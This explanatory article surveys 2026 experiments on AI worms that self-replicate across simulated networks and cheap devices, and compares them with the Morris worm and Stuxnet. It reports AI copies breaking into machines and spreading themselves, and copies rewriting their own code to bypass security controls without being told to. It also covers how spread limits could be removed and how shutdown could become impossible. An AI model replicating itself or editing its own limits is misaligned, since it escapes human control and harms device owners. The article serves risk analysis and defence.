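Guan and colleagues tested a worm that did keep retrying. In June 2026 they described 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The network included Linux and Windows machines and imitations of small household or office devices. Each machine had at least one planted flaw of a kind common in real companies, and none had antivirus or other active defences. The researchers started one copy of the worm with no information about the network and left it alone for seven days.

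On average, the worm correctly identified flaws on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also states that the worm successfully attacked 73.8% of the network, but that percentage is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws it had identified. As a share of all 33 machines, 23.1 is 70%.

Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. The worm still spread because other copies tried the same machine again, sometimes with a different approach. In a test on three machines with flaws published after the model's training, the worm got full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using public descriptions of the flaws that the researchers had made available.

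The number of infected machines grew at a roughly steady pace, then slowed as the easier targets ran out. It did not double repeatedly like the copies in the worked examples for the two older worms. But a network of 33 machines is too small to show whether growth would have accelerated with more targets.

The copies coordinated much better than Morris's. Before attacking a machine, a copy reserved it so that no other copy would attack it at the same time. Each new copy also received a list of the remaining targets and skipped machines that already had a copy. This avoids most of the waste in Morris's worm, which checked for duplicates only after a new copy had arrived, but it doesn't limit the total number of copies. It might also bring back the problem that led Morris to weaken his check, since a defender who could make a machine look occupied might keep copies away from it.

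### Whether the model itself spread

Guan and colleagues had too few graphics processors to give every simulated network its own, so in the main trials all copies sent their requests to a shared pool. The figure of 20.4 machines therefore refers to copies of the control program, not of the model. They tested installing the model separately, on machines with real graphics processors, and it worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They note that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single processor.

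The gap is wider in the study that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published on 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether AI could spread across cheap household devices. They ran separate tests of different parts of the problem:

- They connected 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, so that together they could run a model with 26 billion parameters. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report, the researchers set this up themselves.
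- They gave a model with 9 billion parameters the task of installing another small model on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight.
- They let GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, spread a small model across eight test nodes that imitated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

The last test most resembles a worm, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the researchers had greatly simplified it. They had left access to the nodes open, so GLM-5.2 did not have to carry out a real break-in. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the nodes, so it ran on a separate server. It installed Llama 3.1 8B instead, a model about a hundredth of its size. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence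 without GLM-5.2's help.

Popular accounts tend to treat these tests as one. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, says the replication experiment took place on the television boxes, which would mean a model had spread across real household devices. The table lists what ran the attack separately from what arrived on the new machine.

| Experiment | How the attacker got in | Where the controlling model ran | What it installed |
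|---|---|---|---|
| May, Qwen models | Easy planted flaws | On the attacking machine | The same model, ready to continue |
| May, Claude and GPT models | Easy planted flaws | On their companies' computers | A Qwen model |
| June, main trials | Planted flaws of many kinds | In a shared pool of processors | The worm's control program |
| October, eight nodes | Access left open | On a separate server | A much smaller model |

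Only the Qwen runs in May show a model breaking into a machine, copying its own parameters there and producing a copy that could do the same. The June trials are much better evidence about spread through a varied network. None of these studies combined the two, though Guan and colleagues came close by testing both parts of the same worm.

In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech cybersecurity professor who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objects to calling Anthropic's work "self-replicating" because when 15 devices share one model, none of them holds a complete copy. He expects a real AI botnet, a network of hijacked devices, to put a small coordinating program on most machines and direct it from elsewhere. On the definition Spafford used, that program might still be a worm if it carried everything it needed to spread, but it would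 not be fully working by itself if it depended on a distant model. Defenders could then leave it without direction by cutting its connection to the model.

### Limits that a copy can rewrite

Several times, copies of the worm in the June study rewrote parts of their own code to get around security controls on their machines, although the researchers had not told them to improve themselves. According to Guan and colleagues, the changes followed failed attempts to break in or copy. The controls were obstacles to the model's assigned task, so it could have made these changes without any wish to escape.

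The Morris worm and Stuxnet could not have done this. They could exceed a limit only if their makers had made a mistake or left a gap. For example, no copy of Stuxnet could postpone its own end date.

Guan and colleagues' phrase "local security controls" covers more than spread limits, so their finding isn't direct evidence that an AI worm would remove an end date or a counter. They also built their worm to reach as many machines as possible, so the trials did not test whether copies would stop at a quota. But an end date is only a few lines of code or a setting on the host. A copy that can edit its own program could also edit the date, and if it passes on the altered program, later copies will start without the limit.

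Even a small chance that a copy will disable its end date could matter in a large outbreak. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one in 1,000 for each copy. In a laboratory trial with 20 copies, the chance that at least one would disable its end date is about 2%, so the limit would usually hold. With 5,000 copies, the chance is more than 99%. The worm would then continue to spread from the few copies that had disabled the date, even though all the others stopped. End dates have a good record in older worms, but those programs could not change them.

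The researchers enforced their limits from the computers that ran the simulation rather than through the worm's own code. These computers sat outside the virtual machines, where no copy had access, and by default they blocked traffic leaving the network. Because a copy might have altered the worm's logs, Guan and colleagues also checked each machine directly to see what was running on it. This approach is sound for an experiment, but it depends on controlling every host. Someone who releases a worm onto other people's computers lacks that control, so any limits have to be built into the copies.

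Training a model to refuse can also limit copying. In the May study, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. The smaller Qwen models refused much less often, and Qwen3.6-35B never did. Air and colleagues used 22 versions of the prompt, some of which presented the task as a competition or a safety test, so these are not refusal rates for one fixed request. The results still show that refusals are a poor substitute for a limit on spread, because a model that refuses half the time will start copying after a few more tries, and a refusal at the start doesn't limit the number of copies once a run is under way.

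People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest success rate in the May study. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to build safeguards into an open-weight model that would stop it from acting as a worm.

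Copies might also inherit improvements without any change to their code. In one of Anthropic's tests, each generation left notes for the next about what had worked when installing a model. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Bailey thinks a botnet would have to retrain its models to really change its behaviour, and Anthropic did not attempt retraining. Notes are a much weaker form of change, but they could also pass advice about getting round a limit from copy to copy.

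### Compared with the older worms

In some respects AI makes a worse worm than the programs of 1988 and 2010. The table sets the experiments beside them.

| | Morris worm | Stuxnet | AI systems in the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a copy carries | A 99-line program and two versions of the main program | Files that needed 5 megabytes free on a drive | Usually many gigabytes, unless the model runs elsewhere |
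| Computing power | An ordinary Sun 3 or VAX | Almost any Windows computer of its time | A data-centre processor, or 15 television boxes for a very slow model |
| Speed | Sites across the United States within hours | Thousands of systems within a few months of reaching one steel maker | About 54 minutes per machine in the May chain; an estimated 28 to 150 hours on cheap boxes |
| Unfamiliar machines | Failed on any other type | Quit on unsupported versions of Windows | Can try to work out a new installation |
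| Recall | No channel to the copies | Servers, which others later blocked or redirected | No central point, if copies run their own models |

The most obvious limit on self-copying AI is the model's size. If each parameter takes two bytes, a model with 27 billion parameters fills 54 gigabytes, more than 10,000 times the free space Stuxnet required on a removable drive. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the transfer alone would take 72 minutes. According to Tom's Hardware, traffic on this scale should be very easy to detect. A copy can avoid sending the file by downloading the model from a public site, as some did in the May study without the researchers suggesting it. However, the site could block the download, which would give defenders another way to intervene.

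The size of a model might prevent an exact repeat of the 1988 overload. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold two copies of a 54-gigabyte model, so dozens of models could not pile up there as copies of the Morris worm did. But many small control programs could send questions to the same model. Guan and colleagues mention this bottleneck as a limit on speed, and to the machine's owner it would look much like what happened in 1988.

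Cheap devices don't have this much memory, and they run AI models very slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double in number. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would take the AI agents about 6,300 years of work in total, but the copies would work at the same time, so the spread would be much faster. Going from one device to two million takes 21 doublings, or nine weeks at three days each. This estimate assumes that the worm never runs short of vulnerable devices and that nobody removes any copies.

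Even a botnet of two million television boxes would have little computing power for its own reasoning. Anthropic estimates that it could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with a combined output similar to that of 40 H100 processors, which are common in data centres. But hijacked devices can still do harm that needs little reasoning. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, built from home routers and cameras, flooded an internet company with traffic and knocked Amazon, PayPal and other sites offline for many users.

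AI has a clearer advantage on unfamiliar machines. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, but Bailey explains that its makers had to do some work for each new type of chip, as Morris would have had to for a third family of computers. A model that can install software by reading error messages could take over that work, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated this convincingly. In the June trials, the worm had particular trouble with web applications and Windows commands.

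The same ability makes repairing individual flaws a weaker defence than it was against older worms. Repairs to finger and sendmail permanently closed two of the Morris worm's routes, but Guan and colleagues' worm could look for another flaw when one attack failed. It could also return to machines that defenders had cleaned, so they had to close every route the model could find.

How the copies can be stopped depends on where their model runs. If they rely on a commercial model, its provider can cut them off. If they share a model running on a few stolen processors, defenders can look for those processors, although Guan and colleagues designed their worm to switch to another when one disappeared. If every copy runs its own model, someone has to deal with each machine separately.

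Anthropic suggests that internet providers could isolate infected customers, a measure that reportedly removed 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. A worm that was still spreading could grow back from the remaining 8%. If it doubled every three days, it would return to its former size in about 11 days, provided that the cleaned devices were still vulnerable. Providers would have to keep isolating customers until someone repaired the devices or changed their passwords.

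### How near the danger is

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year or less AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Zhou and Freeman make a narrower claim. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they expect one with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's performance in their simplified test by the end of 2026, and they think small replicators may be possible soon after.

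This projection relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability and may be a poor guide to copying. In the May study, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working copy in 16% of the runs it didn't refuse, while GPT-5.1, released the same month, failed in all 85. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B, a model more than four times its size. The second comparison supports Zhou and Freeman's view that small models can catch up quickly, but both comparisons suggest that the projected date could be much too early or much too late. Canal told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but added that Anthropic probably has information he lacks.

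Other specialists doubt that the results would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring at a company could make the outcome much less frightening. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reprints his remarks on the May study from The Guardian. In the same coverage, Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said that people were rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers.

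O'Reilly's objection is a good one, and the experiments don't answer it. Air and colleagues used easy flaws with no defences. Guan and colleagues write that their results do not measure how well the worm would find rare targets in a well-protected network or survive active monitoring. They maintain that this limits only their prototype, since they have shown that reasoning, copying and stolen computing power can work together. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such a worm is impossible, but it doesn't support an estimate of how far one would spread. A worm that reached 62% of a network where every machine was vulnerable might die out where only one in 50 was.

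Zhou and Freeman left even more untested, including real break-ins and any spread through commercial data centres. They accept that their replicator might be slow, and describe one possible form as a "digital slime mold" living on poorly protected devices. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they advise people to prepare for a world in which such programs are "here to stay".

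Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see AI, and it filed to go public soon after publishing the study. Canal thinks AI companies are more likely to be worried about reckless competitors than looking for publicity. The companies' own rules give self-copying less weight than they once did. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a model's release.

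Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will do anything fundamentally new. He thinks they will mainly make attacks cheaper by automating work that people now do for each type of device. He recommends the usual precautions of fixing flaws, separating networks and using good passwords. These would have closed many of the routes in the June trials, where the planted weaknesses included default passwords and flaws that software makers had fixed years earlier. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, which works equally well against a worm that uses a fixed list of passwords and one that generates its own.
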